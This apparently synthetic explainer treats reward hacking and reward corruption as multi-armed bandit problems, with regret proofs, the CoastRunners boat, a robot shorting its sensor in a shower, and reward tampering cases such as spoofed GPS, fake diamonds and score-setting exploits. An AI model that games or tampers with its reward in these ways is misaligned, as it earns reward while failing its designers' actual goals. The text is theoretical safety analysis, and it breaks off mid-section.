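# Corrupted and misspecified rewards in multi-armed bandits: what one-step models show about reward hacking

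## What is a corrupted reward, and how is it written as a bandit?

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice. In each round, a learner picks one of several options (the arms) and receives a number, the reward, that depends on the arm. The learner does not know at the start which arms give high rewards. The statistician William R. Thompson introduced the problem in 1933 because he wanted medical trials to shift patients towards the better treatment while the trials were still running. The name came later, from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine.

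Most work on bandits assumes that an arm with a higher reward is better. AI safety researchers use the same model to study what happens when the reward the learner receives differs from what its designers care about. Behaviour that earns a high reward without accomplishing the intended task is called reward hacking.

The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that played the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that bring more reward. Human players understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect racing performance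 well enough, and included the game in an internal benchmark. The trained agent circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

The learning itself worked correctly. DeepMind (2020) explains the case as a result of reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps toward a goal as well as for reaching it. These extra rewards can change which behaviour is optimal, and here they made circling yield more reward than racing.

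Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, discuss the boat alongside a hypothetical household robot. The robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reading. The robot's problem is broken hardware, while the boat's was a badly chosen score, but in both cases the reward is high and the designers get little or nothing that they wanted.

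### The bandit and its regret

There are n arms, and the learner picks arm a_t in round t. A *policy* is a rule, possibly randomized, that chooses the next arm based on the earlier picks and their observed rewards. Picking an arm does not affect which arms are available in later rounds or what rewards they give. The learner sees only the reward of the arm it picked, so it has to try some arms that look poor to find out whether they are.

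*Regret* measures how well a policy does. If r(a) is the average reward of arm a, the regret after T rounds is

Regret(T) = T · max_a r(a) − E[ r(a_1) + r(a_2) + … + r(a_T) ],

where E stands for the expected value. The first term is what someone who knew the best arm would collect by choosing it every time, and the second is what the policy collects. In ordinary bandit problems good policies exist whose regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows. Regret depends on the environment, which the learner does not know, so theorists often work with *worst-case regret*: the largest regret that the policy suffers in any environment the model allows.

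### From the bandit to the corrupt reward MDP

What a boat or robot can do next depends on where it is. The usual model for this is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition rule. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. An agent in an MDP may do well to accept a poor reward now to reach a better state later. Bandits leave out this consideration, and *Gaussian Processes and Statistical Decision-making in Non-Euclidean Spaces* (2022) accordingly defines a bandit as an MDP with a single state, though it cautions that this may not be the most fruitful way to think about bandits.

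Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues add one component to the MDP. Their *corrupt reward MDP* (CRMDP) has a *true reward*, r, which expresses what the designers value, and a *corruption function*, C, which turns the true reward in each state into the *observed reward*, r-hat, that the agent receives:

r-hat(s) = C_s( r(s) ).

All rewards lie between 0 and 1. In an honest state, C_s leaves the reward unchanged. In the shower, C_s maps every true reward to 1, so the agent always observes 1. For the boat, C raises the observed reward on the lagoon loop and can leave it unchanged on the rest of the course.

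The modeller has to supply the true reward, because nothing in the game records it. Everitt and colleagues note that for the boat it could be the finishing position or the finishing time, depending on what the designers intended. They describe the true reward of circling as very low, while the conference version of their paper gives it as always 0, but the argument is the same either way.

A CRMDP attaches rewards to states, so a CRMDP with only one state would have only one reward. To get a bandit with n arms, we can use n states, one per arm, and let action i lead to state i from any state. Everitt and colleagues use this construction in one of their proofs. The current state then doesn't affect which states the agent can reach next, so the model is equivalent to a bandit. Each arm a has a true reward r(a) and an observed reward r-hat(a) = C_a( r(a) ).

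The agent knows neither r nor C. It knows at most a class of environments that includes its own, and it learns about the rewards only through r-hat. Because regret is measured in true reward, the agent cannot compute its own regret, even from a complete record of what it observed. A policy may earn the highest possible observed reward and still miss almost all the true reward it could have earned.

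### Noise averages out and corruption does not

Even in ordinary bandit problems, a single reward is unreliable because rewards are random. Standard methods handle this by averaging over repeated pulls. Suppose an uncorrupted arm gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, so its true value is 0.5. The average of k rewards is typically within about 0.5/√k of that value, which is 0.05 after 100 pulls and 0.005 after 10,000.

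Now take the shower, with a true reward of 0 and a sensor stuck at 1. The average reading is 1 after the first pull and 1 after the ten-thousandth. Suppose the sensor is erratic as well, and shows 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. Repetition still does its job, and the average settles at 0.9, which is an excellent estimate of the wrong quantity. In symbols, each reading is

r(a) + b(a) + noise,

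where b(a) is a systematic error belonging to the arm. Averaging removes the noise and leaves r(a) + b(a), which is r-hat(a). This is why Everitt and colleagues call corruption a harder problem than noise: the observed reward may not be an unbiased estimate of the true one. More data narrows the learner's uncertainty about r-hat and does nothing to the gap between r-hat and r.

A systematic error would do limited harm if it were small. If no arm's observed reward differs from its true reward by more than ε, the arm with the highest observed reward has a true reward at most 2ε below that of the best arm. In the worst case, the chosen arm's observed reward is ε too high and the best arm's is ε too low. Everitt and colleagues reject this assumption because all their examples violate it. The loop in the lagoon and the shower both have observed rewards near the top of the scale and true rewards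 near the bottom. Everitt and colleagues instead limit how many states are corrupt and allow the error in each of those to be of any size.

### Misspecified reward, faulty sensor, tampering

The reading on an arm can be wrong for several reasons, which a designer would want to distinguish. With a *misspecified reward*, the mechanism works as intended but computes the wrong quantity. CoastRunners counted targets correctly, but the count was a poor proxy for racing. A reward learned from human judgements, rather than written by hand, can be wrong in the same way. With a *faulty sensor*, the designers may have chosen the right quantity, but the instrument misreports it, as in the shower example. *Tampering* means that the agent acts to change the mechanism that produces its reward.

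In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use "reward corruption" for unintended reward that arises for any reason. They reserve "reward tampering" for cases where the agent inappropriately influences the reward process, which excludes merely gaming a badly written reward. They also distinguish between tampering with the reward function, which is typically a program running on a nearby computer, and tampering with the information that reaches it. As an example of the first, some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player execute arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could in principle use it to set the score directly.

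Their example of the latter is a small grid in which an agent should push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area. The reward program calculates the reward from only the few tiles in the agent's view. Certain tiles add a fake diamond to that view when the agent steps on them. An agent gets the largest observed reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, without having to move any real ones.

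The categories overlap more than their definitions suggest. The 2019 paper's hypothetical cases of input tampering include a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at the destination, and stops driving. This closely resembles the robot in the shower, which the 2017 paper lists as a sensory error, separately from its example of an agent that hijacks its own reward channel. One can describe the robot as having wandered into a place where the sensor fails, or as having short-circuited the sensor by stepping under the water.

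A CRMDP does not specify which description is right, because its corruption function gives only the observed reward for each state and true reward, not how the two came to differ. Everitt and colleagues state that the source of the corruption is "unimportant" in the standard model. This is useful because theorems about CRMDPs can then be applied without first classifying the borderline cases. The same theorem covers the boat, the shower and the hijacked channel, provided that a fixed corruption function describes each of them.

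The drawback is that the model cannot represent whether the agent caused the error. Suppose an arm shows 1 but is worth 0. Its sensor may have broken before the learner arrived, or pulling the arm may be what breaks it. The arm has the same C in both cases, and a learner that pulls it forever suffers the same regret. But if all the arms share a sensor that stays broken once it breaks, the learner's earlier pulls can also make the readings on honest arms wrong, and no fixed C describes that. Everitt and colleagues list a corruption function that changes over time in response to the agent's actions among their open questions. The distinction also matters for repairs, since a waterproof sensor would have prevented the error in the shower example but not the one in the boat example.

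### Ten arms

For example, a bandit might have ten arms and no noise. Arms one to nine have true rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and their observed rewards equal their true rewards. Arm ten has an observed reward of 1.0 but a true reward of 0, so the best choice is arm nine.

| Policy | Observed reward per round | True reward per round | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the highest reading (arm ten) | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
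| Uniform random choice | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Always arm nine | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

A learner that maximises observed reward tries every arm once, sees that arm ten shows the most, and stays there. From then on it loses 0.9 per round, or 900 over a thousand rounds. Uniform choice collects the average of the ten true rewards, 4.5/10 = 0.45, so it loses 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45 per round, half as much as the learner. Measured by observed reward, the learner does better than uniform choice, and the policy that is actually the best of the three appears to fall short by 0.1 in every round.

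The learner's loss depends heavily on which arm's reward is corrupted and what value it shows. If arm ten had shown 0.85, its reward would still have been corrupt, but the same learner would have chosen arm nine and lost nothing. If arm ten had correctly shown 0 and arm nine had wrongly shown 0, the learner would have chosen arm eight and lost 0.1. The loss is large when the error lifts a worthless arm above all the others, because maximising the observed reward then selects that arm.

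The figure for random choice depends on the rewards of the other arms. If eight of the nine honest arms were worth 0.1 and only one 0.9, uniform choice would collect 0.17 per round and lose 0.73, not much better than the maximiser.

Everitt and colleagues ran an experiment close to this one on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, a goal tile showed its true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. They trained an agent by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates from experience how much reward each action eventually brings, and had it move at random a tenth of the time. After a million steps, the agent's observed reward averaged 0.92 over 100 runs, while its true reward averaged less than 0.01.

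Even a cleverer learner could not tell from the readings that arm ten is corrupt, because they would be identical if arm ten were uncorrupted and really worth 1.0. In that case the maximiser's regret would be zero. A learner that knew arm ten was the only arm that could be corrupt could settle on arm nine and lose at most 0.1 per round either way. If it knows only that some arm may be corrupt, arm nine is no safer than the rest, since it could be the worthless one. Everitt and colleagues prove that when any corruption is possible, no policy can guarantee low regret.

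## What does a one-step model leave out, and when is that legitimate?

The learner in the ten-arm example can pick arm ten in any round, but the CoastRunners boat had to steer into the lagoon before it could collect points there, and it could not reach the finish line while it circled. A bandit model leaves out this kind of constraint, in which earlier actions limit what the learner can do next. Whether that matters depends on the problem, so we start with the simplest model and examine what each addition changes.

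### Four models

The simplest case is a single choice with the observed rewards already known. In the ten-arm example, the learner sees all the readings, from 0.1 to 1.0, and picks once. It has nothing to explore, but if it picks the arm that reads 1.0, it gets a true reward of 0. Reward hacking can therefore happen without trial and error, when a learner picks the highest reading from a list that contains errors.

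In a repeated bandit, the learner isn't given a list of readings and must spend a round to get each one. If it tries all ten arms once, it collects 4.5 in true reward. Pulling arm nine in all ten rounds would have given it 9, so exploring loses 4.5. The learner then settles on arm ten because of the corrupted reading and loses 0.9 per round. After five more rounds, the loss from the corrupted reading equals the loss from exploration, and only the loss from the corrupted reading keeps growing.

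In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a situation (the context) before it chooses, and the best arm may differ between situations. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the model by a condition on the world state w:

p( w_t | w_{t−1}, a_t ) = p( w_t ).

Neither the previous situation nor the learner's action affects which situation comes up next. One of its examples is online advertising, where the page a visitor opens determines which advert is relevant, but the advert doesn't affect which page the next visitor opens. Corruption can also depend on the context. If bots inflate the clicks on one website, an advert's reading is wrong there and correct elsewhere.

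Unlike a bandit, an MDP lets actions affect the next situation. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) describes it as a sequence of contextual bandits in which the context depends on earlier states and actions. The learner therefore has to plan, which *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes can be difficult even when no uncertainty remains. It also has to do *credit assignment*, which means working out which earlier actions contributed to a reward. For example, the boat's turn towards the lagoon earned no points itself, so the training algorithm had to trace the later points back to the turn.

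| Model | State or situation | Exploration over time | Credit assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single choice, readings known | None | No | No |
| Repeated bandit | None | Yes | No |
| Contextual bandit | Given from outside | Yes | No |
| MDP | Partly the result of earlier actions | Yes, unless the model is known | Yes |

### Three conditions for a faithful reduction

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) draws the contextual bandit and the MDP as causal diagrams. The MDP has an arrow from each action to the next state, and the contextual bandit doesn't. A modeller who treats a sequential problem as a bandit is deleting that arrow. This is harmless if three things hold:

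1. The action does not change which options the learner has later, or what those options are truly worth.
2. The action does not change the channel through which later rewards reach the learner.
3. The feedback on an action is complete before the next choice, so that the reading reflects everything the action brings about.

Ordinary bandit theory has little reason to separate changes in the arms from changes in how their rewards are measured. *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Neighborhood Selection in Local Search* (2026), for example, requires only that the agent's actions leave future reward distributions unchanged. The distinction is useful when rewards can be corrupted, because an arm's observed rewards can drop if either the arm or the measurement gets worse, and the learner can't tell which happened from the observed rewards alone.

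The standard way of training a language model on human preferences meets all three conditions. Developers collect human judgements of the model's answers, fit a reward model that predicts those judgements, and then train the language model to score well on it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the prompts come from a fixed dataset, the model's answer does not define the next prompt, and the reward model scores the answer as a whole. The prompt is therefore the context, and the complete answer is the arm. If the developers freeze the reward model during training, the reward function also stays the same.

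The match is less obvious when a model is trained to reason at length, because it writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token could count as an action. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is still a contextual bandit under the assumptions used for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The "state" is only the text so far, a program checks the final answer, and the algorithm gives every token an equal share of the credit, so the whole answer can be treated as one arm.

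One study compared the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO with a simpler loop in which the model generates answers, a checker labels them right or wrong, and supervised training uses the labels. The two performed comparably on mathematical benchmarks including GSM8K and Countdown. This is decent evidence that the training made little use of credit assignment in those tasks. The conclusion depends on how the developers assigned the reward, though, and doesn't cover methods that score intermediate steps separately.

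A bandit model can stop fitting the same language model once people use it. In a conversation, the user's next message depends on the last answer, so the language model's choice affects the next context. And if developers collect new judgements of its answers and refit the reward model on them, earlier answers affect how the reward model scores later ones.

Agents that use tools more plainly violate the condition on later options. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) contrasts preference training, which it writes as an MDP that ends after one step, with training agents to act over many steps. An agent may call a search tool or modify its environment, and what it observes next depends on what it did. A coding agent that deletes a file in step three cannot read it in step ten. If a bandit model treats each step as a separate pull, it may show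 no harm from the deletion.

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives an example of how badly a bandit analysis can go when earlier actions affect later rewards. It uses losses, which a learner wants to keep low, instead of rewards. The loss in the first round is 0. In every later round, all arms have a loss of 1 if the learner picked a particular arm y first, and 0 otherwise. A learner that starts with y can't reduce its later losses, so its total loss over a thousand rounds is 999. A learner that picks its first arm uniformly from ten has an expected loss of about 100.

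Yet the standard regret used for this kind of problem is zero. It compares the learner's pick in each round with what another arm would have given after the same history, and at that point all the arms are equally bad. Arora and colleagues point out that an algorithm could even exploit this by finding an action that makes all later losses equal to 1 and repeating it, which would keep its regret low without it learning to choose well.

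They propose *policy regret* instead, which compares the learner with what would have happened if it had played the other arm from the start. The two measures agree for arms with fixed values, as in the ten-arm example. They differ when the environment reacts, and *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) still treats policy regret as the natural benchmark there. The bandit model is wrong whether we interpret the first pull in the example as changing what the arms are worth or, if the losses are only sensor readings, as breaking the sensor.

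Feedback can be incomplete even when one choice doesn't affect the next. In a medical trial of the sort Thompson had in mind, treating one patient doesn't usually change the options for the next. But suppose a drug relieves pain in the first week and damages the heart after two years, and the trial records only the first week. The recorded reward is then high while the true reward is low, even though every instrument works.

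A modeller can still write this as a bandit by letting the corruption function account for the missing two years, but the model then leaves out the most obvious fix, which is to wait for the full result. If the feedback is late but eventually complete, the problem is milder. The learner must make some choices before it has the evidence, but the evidence isn't misleading when it arrives.

### The bandit inside the corrupt reward proofs

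A CRMDP is a sequential model, but some of the main results about CRMDPs use hardly any of the sequential structure. Everitt and colleagues prove that two natural kinds of learner can suffer almost the worst possible regret. The environment in their proof is effectively a bandit, because action k leads to state k from any state.

The bandit construction deliberately makes it easy to move between states. If a learner did badly in a maze, the cause might be that it fell into a trap, or that it found a good state but couldn't stay there. The proof rules out these explanations by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that every state has an action for staying there. The bandit satisfies both assumptions because the agent reaches state k in one step by taking action k, and stays there by taking action k again. Only the wrong reward readings can then explain why the learners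 fail.

Assuming that an agent can stay wherever it likes strengthens the negative result but weakens positive results, because a guarantee that requires the assumption covers fewer environments. Everitt and colleagues note that "except in bandits and toy problems" real environments typically do not satisfy it. Their simplest guarantee about random choice also uses this assumption, so it applies directly to bandits, but a boat that must keep moving would need a separate argument.

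### Which results carry over

The asymmetry follows from the definition of worst-case regret. Let B be a class of bandit problems and M a larger class of environments that contains all of B. For any policy π,

worst-case regret of π over M ≥ worst-case regret of π over B,

because the worst environment in M is at least as bad as the worst one in B. If every policy has a worst-case regret of at least 0.5 per round over B, then every policy also has at least 0.5 over M. Planning ability and clever exploration can't help, since the environment may turn out to be the bandit, where there is nothing to plan.

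The lower bound applies to M only if M contains the bandit, with the same uncertainty about which readings are wrong. If every environment in M includes a trusted laboratory where the agent can check any reward, the plain bandit is not in M and the bound does not apply. The bound is also about a class and need not hold in any particular environment, so showing that a specific system is in danger requires evidence about that system. For example, if the robot's shower is behind a locked door, the faulty sensor reading there does no harm, even if the robot would stand under the water forever given the chance.

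The inequality does not carry positive results over from B to M, because a policy with low regret over B may do terribly somewhere else in M. Sometimes a positive result does extend, but this takes a new proof. Research on adversarial losses, which can change arbitrarily over time, includes both a result that extends and one that does not. The learner sees its real loss, so these losses are not corrupted readings in the sense of a CRMDP, but they show what happens to a bandit guarantee when states are added.

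For bandits, Arora and colleagues cite a regret bound of √(7 T k log k) for EXP3, a standard randomized algorithm, with k arms and T rounds, so the regret per round tends to zero as T grows. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition* (2019) obtains a similar result for MDPs whose losses change arbitrarily between episodes while the transition rule stays fixed, even if the learner doesn't know the rule. That bound also grows with √T, with additional factors for the number of states and the length of an episode.

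The picture changes when the transitions can also vary arbitrarily. Jin (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, describes learning with vanishing regret as impossible in that case. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, put it in terms of episode length. They report a best achievable regret, measured against policies that can use the whole history of an episode, of roughly

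√( (S·A)^H · K )

for S states, A actions, H steps per episode and K episodes. This does become small relative to K eventually, so "impossible" is a bit strong if the episode length is fixed and the learner has unlimited time. But with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, (S·A)^H is 40^10, or about 10^16. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner needs that many episodes before its average regret falls to 1 per episode.

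Schlisselberg and colleagues also explain what goes wrong, using a policy's *occupancy measure*, the probability that it is in each state and takes each action at each step. The policy's expected loss is the sum of the losses weighted by these probabilities. If the transitions are fixed, the probabilities for a given policy stay the same, so the learner can use earlier episodes to learn how the policy would distribute its time in the next one. If the transitions change, the probabilities change too.

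When the transitions can vary at only Λ fixed steps of each episode, the exponential growth is in Λ instead of the full length H. A modeller who has checked that the transitions are stable at most steps can therefore avoid much of this growth.

### Whole policies as arms

An MDP becomes a bandit if each arm is a complete policy. Pulling an arm means following its policy for a whole episode, and the reward is the episode's total. There is no credit assignment within the episode, because the learner doesn't have to work out which action earned the reward. Samineni and colleagues similarly treat a complete answer as one arm.

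Treating a whole episode as one pull accounts for delayed consequences only within that episode. If the environment resets afterwards, the next arm is tested under the same conditions. But if a broken sensor stays broken, or a robot that fell down the stairs is not put back, the pull has changed the conditions for every later pull.

Arora and colleagues consider an intermediate case, in which losses depend only on the current action and the last m actions. They run an ordinary bandit algorithm but repeat each arm it chooses for a batch of τ rounds, where τ is larger than m, and give the algorithm only the batch's average loss. Earlier arms affect only the first m rounds of a batch, so the remaining rounds measure the current arm alone. Longer batches reduce the effect of earlier arms on the average but leave the algorithm fewer decisions. Balancing the two gives a policy regret that grows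 as T^(2/3), compared with the usual √T. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000. They also prove that if losses can depend on all past actions, no algorithm can guarantee a policy regret that grows more slowly than T.

Even with perfect resets there is the matter of size. Take a grid with 25 tiles and four possible moves on each. A policy that always makes the same move on the same tile involves 25 separate choices among four moves, so the number of policies is

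4^25 = 2^50 ≈ 1.1 × 10^15.

A simulator running a million episodes per second would take almost 36 years to try each policy once. The grid in the experiment by Everitt and colleagues also lets the agent stay put, which raises the number of policies to 5^25, or about 3 × 10^17. Including policies that use randomness or memory would raise it further.

A large number of rules is not fatal by itself. A contextual bandit with 25 contexts and four arms also has 4^25 possible rules, but the learner can treat it as 25 separate four-arm problems, because its choice in one context doesn't affect which context comes next. The tiles of a grid don't separate like that. What helps instead, when the transitions are fixed, is that the policies share tiles. If d_π(s) is the long-run share of time that policy π spends on tile s, its average observed reward is

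Σ_s d_π(s) · r-hat(s).

A learner that knows how its moves work and has the readings of the 25 tiles can calculate any policy's observed value without trying it. Treating the policies as unrelated arms ignores this structure.

The shared tiles also spread corruption. Suppose tile s* is the only corrupt one. The observed average of every policy that spends time there is wrong by

d_π(s*) · ( r-hat(s*) − r(s*) ).

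In the grid experiment, the corrupt tile has an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, while the observed and true rewards are both 0.9 for the goal tile and 0.1 for empty tiles. An agent that can move in four directions but can't stay put can step back and forth between the corrupt tile and an empty neighbour. Its average observed reward is then (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55, but its average true reward is (0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.05. If the goal and corrupt tiles aren't adjacent, alternating between the goal tile and an empty neighbour gives an average of 0.5 by both measures, so the corrupt loop has a higher observed reward but a tenth of the true reward.

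The corruption inflates more than one arm. Suppose the route from the start to the corrupt loop uses five tiles in total. The policy's moves on the other 20 tiles then have no effect, so 4^20 policies, about 1.1 × 10^12, behave identically and have the same inflated average. Other routes to the tile add more such policies.

The corruption count q is 1 out of 25 if we count states, but more than a trillion if we count arms. A bandit guarantee that tolerates a few bad arms therefore offers little protection here. Picking at random among the top-scoring policies also offers little protection because, as Everitt and colleagues observe, the sample may consist of different ways of collecting reward from the same corrupt state.

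## Why can no learner succeed if any reward might be corrupt?

Suppose arm one of a two-armed bandit always reads 1 and arm two always reads 0. If the sensor works, arm one is worth 1 and the learner should always pull it. But if the sensor is wired backwards, so that it shows 1 − r when the true reward is r, the readings are the same even though arm one is worth 0 and arm two is worth 1.

A learner that pulls arm one in a fraction p of the rounds loses an average of 1 − p per round if the sensor works and p if it is reversed. These losses add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more.

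| Policy | Regret per round, working sensor | Regret per round, reversed sensor | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always arm one | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always arm two | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Each arm half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Experimenting doesn't help, because the readings are the same with either sensor, so p must be the same. Over a thousand rounds, every policy loses at least 500 with one of the two sensors.

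Everitt and colleagues describe the household robot similarly. The robot does badly by standing in the shower if the shower's reading is corrupt, and by baking cakes if the reading for cakes is corrupt and the shower is as good as it looks. People know which of these possibilities is absurd, but the robot can't tell because it has only the readings.

### The mirror-image proof

The theorem by Everitt and colleagues extends this argument to any number of arms, and to CRMDPs in general. They call it a No Free Lunch theorem, after Wolpert and Macready's 1997 results on optimisation. It assumes that rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and that every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. The worst-case regret of any policy is then at least half that of the worst policy, however many rounds it plays.

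The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. If the original has true rewards r and corruption function C, the mirror image has

r⁻(a) = 1 − r(a) and C⁻_a(x) = C_a(1 − x).

The mirrored corruption function first turns the reward the right way round and then corrupts it as before. The reading on each arm is therefore unchanged:

C⁻_a( r⁻(a) ) = C_a( 1 − (1 − r(a)) ) = C_a( r(a) ).

Because the readings match, the policy pulls each arm with the same probability in both environments. If its expected total true reward over T rounds is G in the original, then it is T − G in the mirror image, since each arm's true rewards in the two environments add up to 1.

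Now let M be the most that any policy could collect in the original, and m the least. The policy that collects m in the original is the best one in the mirror image, where it collects T − m. The regret of our policy is therefore

M − G in the original, and (T − m) − (T − G) = G − m in the mirror image.

The two regrets add up to M − m whatever the policy does, so the larger is at least (M − m)/2. M − m is also the largest regret that any policy could suffer in the original environment. Choosing the original environment that makes M − m as large as possible gives the theorem. With two or more arms, one such environment has an arm worth 1 and another worth 0. Then M − m = T, and every policy has a worst-case regret of at least T/2.

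For a CRMDP with many states, the proof is the same, except that M and m refer to policies that have to move between states. The mirror image has the same transition rule, so the agent can learn perfectly how its actions move it and still not know where it should go.

Everitt and colleagues find the result unsurprising, because if every corruption function is possible, the observed reward has no connection to the true one. They take it as a reason to state precisely what connection one assumes.

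The theory of *partial monitoring*, which covers repeated choices in which the feedback may differ from the reward, leads to the same conclusion. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) classifies games with finitely many actions by the lowest worst-case regret that a learner can achieve over T rounds. This regret is zero in trivial games and grows roughly as √T in easy games and T^(2/3) in hard ones. In the remaining games, called hopeless, it grows in proportion to T because no feedback lets the learner tell some of the potentially optimal actions apart.

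A bandit with arbitrary corruption is hopeless in this sense because pulling an arm reveals only the observed reward, not the true one. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) gives the same linear regret rate for losses that need not come from a fixed probability distribution.

Some assumptions let the learner fully recover the true rewards from the observed ones. In *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy* (2017), the algorithms rely on corruption functions that are strictly monotonic and that the learner can invert. Suppose the observed reward is 0.8 for arm A and 0.7 for arm B, and the learner knows that arm B is uncorrupted while arm A's corruption function is C(x) = 0.5 + x/2. It can work out that arm A's true reward is only 0.6 and choose arm B.

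Knowing the function isn't enough if it can't be inverted. With C(x) = 4x(1 − x), true rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 both give a reading of 0.64. The shower's sensor gives 1 for everything. The 2017 paper warns that a non-monotonic function may make a poor arm indistinguishable from the best one.

### The best guarantee is no better than random choice

With more than two arms, a bound stronger than half the maximum is possible. Everitt and colleagues do not give it, but the derivation is short.

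Suppose that all n arms show the same number, say 0.5, in every round. Consider n possible environments. In environment i, arm i is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0. The policy gets the same readings in all of these environments, so the expected number of times it pulls arm i, which we can call N_i, does not depend on which environment it is in. Since

N_1 + N_2 + … + N_n = T,

at least one arm has N_i ≤ T/n. In the environment where only that arm is worth anything, the policy collects N_i and the best policy collects T. The regret is

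T − N_i ≥ T · (1 − 1/n).

So every policy has a worst-case regret of at least 1 − 1/n per round. Uniform random choice never does worse than this. It collects the average of the n true rewards, which is at least 1/n times the largest of them because no reward is negative. If the largest is r_max, the regret per round is at most

r_max − r_max/n = r_max · (1 − 1/n) ≤ 1 − 1/n.

The lowest worst-case regret any learner can guarantee is therefore 1 − 1/n per round, where n is the number of arms. This is 0.5 with two arms, 0.9 with ten and 0.999 with a thousand. A learner that always pulls the arm with the highest reading has a worst-case regret of 1 per round, since that arm may be worth 0 while another is worth 1.

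Everitt and colleagues remark that without some assumption about the corruption, "no agent can outperform a random agent". Their theorem doesn't fully prove this. With ten arms, it rules out a worst-case regret below 0.5, but random choice has a worst-case regret of 0.9, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out an agent that achieves 0.6. The bound of 1 − 1/n shows that no agent can have a lower worst-case regret than random choice in a bandit, though many policies still beat random choice when the readings happen to be correct.

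A learner can get the same guarantee without randomness by cycling through the arms in order. It pulls each arm equally often, so after every complete cycle its total regret equals the expected regret of uniform choice. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a related theorem, whose proof pairs a reward function R with its negative. The paper also gives an example with two states, either of which might be the only valuable one. No policy does better in this example than alternating between the states, which loses half of the attainable value.

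Random choice looks nearly as bad as maximising under worst-case regret, because that measure covers environments in which only one arm is any good. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes conditions under which random behaviour is much safer. It compares two extremes: a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward, and a policy that knows the environment but optimises a reward function unrelated to the true one.

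In their example, a humanoid robot will probably fall over and lie there if an untrained neural network controls its joints. But a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world to produce the images that score highest.

In a bandit with n arms, a disastrous arm is as easy to pull as any other, so random choice pulls it once in n rounds on average. The robot needs considerable skill to cause a disaster, so it is unlikely to cause one by acting at random. Marklund and colleagues assume this gap between the two policies and support it with examples, so its size in a real system is still an empirical question.

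### Two corrupt arms out of six

The two-arm example works only if every reading might be corrupt, because the reversed sensor gets both arms wrong. An obvious response is to limit how many arms can be corrupt.

Limiting the number of corrupt arms does not help by itself. Suppose all n arms in the earlier argument have an observed reward of 0. In environment i, arm i has a true reward of 1 and every other arm has a true reward of 0. Only arm i is corrupt in that environment, but the bound is still 1 − 1/n.

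Everitt and colleagues call this a needle-in-a-haystack problem and exclude it by assuming that good options are plentiful. For any δ between 0 and 1, at most a share δ of the arms may have a true reward below δ. For example, at most half of the arms can be worth less than 0.5. They also allow for some states, such as a laboratory, that the designers have made safe from corruption. The assumption about plentiful rewards applies only to the other, risky states, because having many safe and valuable states would make the problem too easy.

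Everitt and colleagues prove that two natural learners can fail almost completely, even when there are many good arms and at most two corrupt ones. One of them maximises expected observed reward, which is the behaviour that Q-learning, in its simplest form, converges to.

The second is a Bayesian learner that maximises expected *true* reward. It starts with a *prior*, which gives a probability to each environment it considers possible, and updates these probabilities after each reading. It uses the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward, so it avoids an arm with a high reading if it concludes that the arm is probably corrupt and worthless.

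A six-armed bandit is enough to show the problem. The observed reward is 1/6 for arm one, 2/6 for arm two, and so on up to 1 for arm six.

| Arm | Observed reward | True reward if no arm is corrupt | True reward if arms one and six are corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Two | 2/6 | 2/6 | 2/6 |
| Three | 3/6 | 3/6 | 3/6 |
| Four | 4/6 | 4/6 | 4/6 |
| Five | 5/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Six | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |

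The six true rewards are the same with and without corruption except for their order, so both cases have equally many good arms. The learner that maximises observed reward settles on arm six. If arms one and six are corrupt, it gets a true reward of 1/6 per round when arm one would have given it 1, so its regret is 5/6 per round. No policy could do worse, because no arm has a true reward below 1/6.

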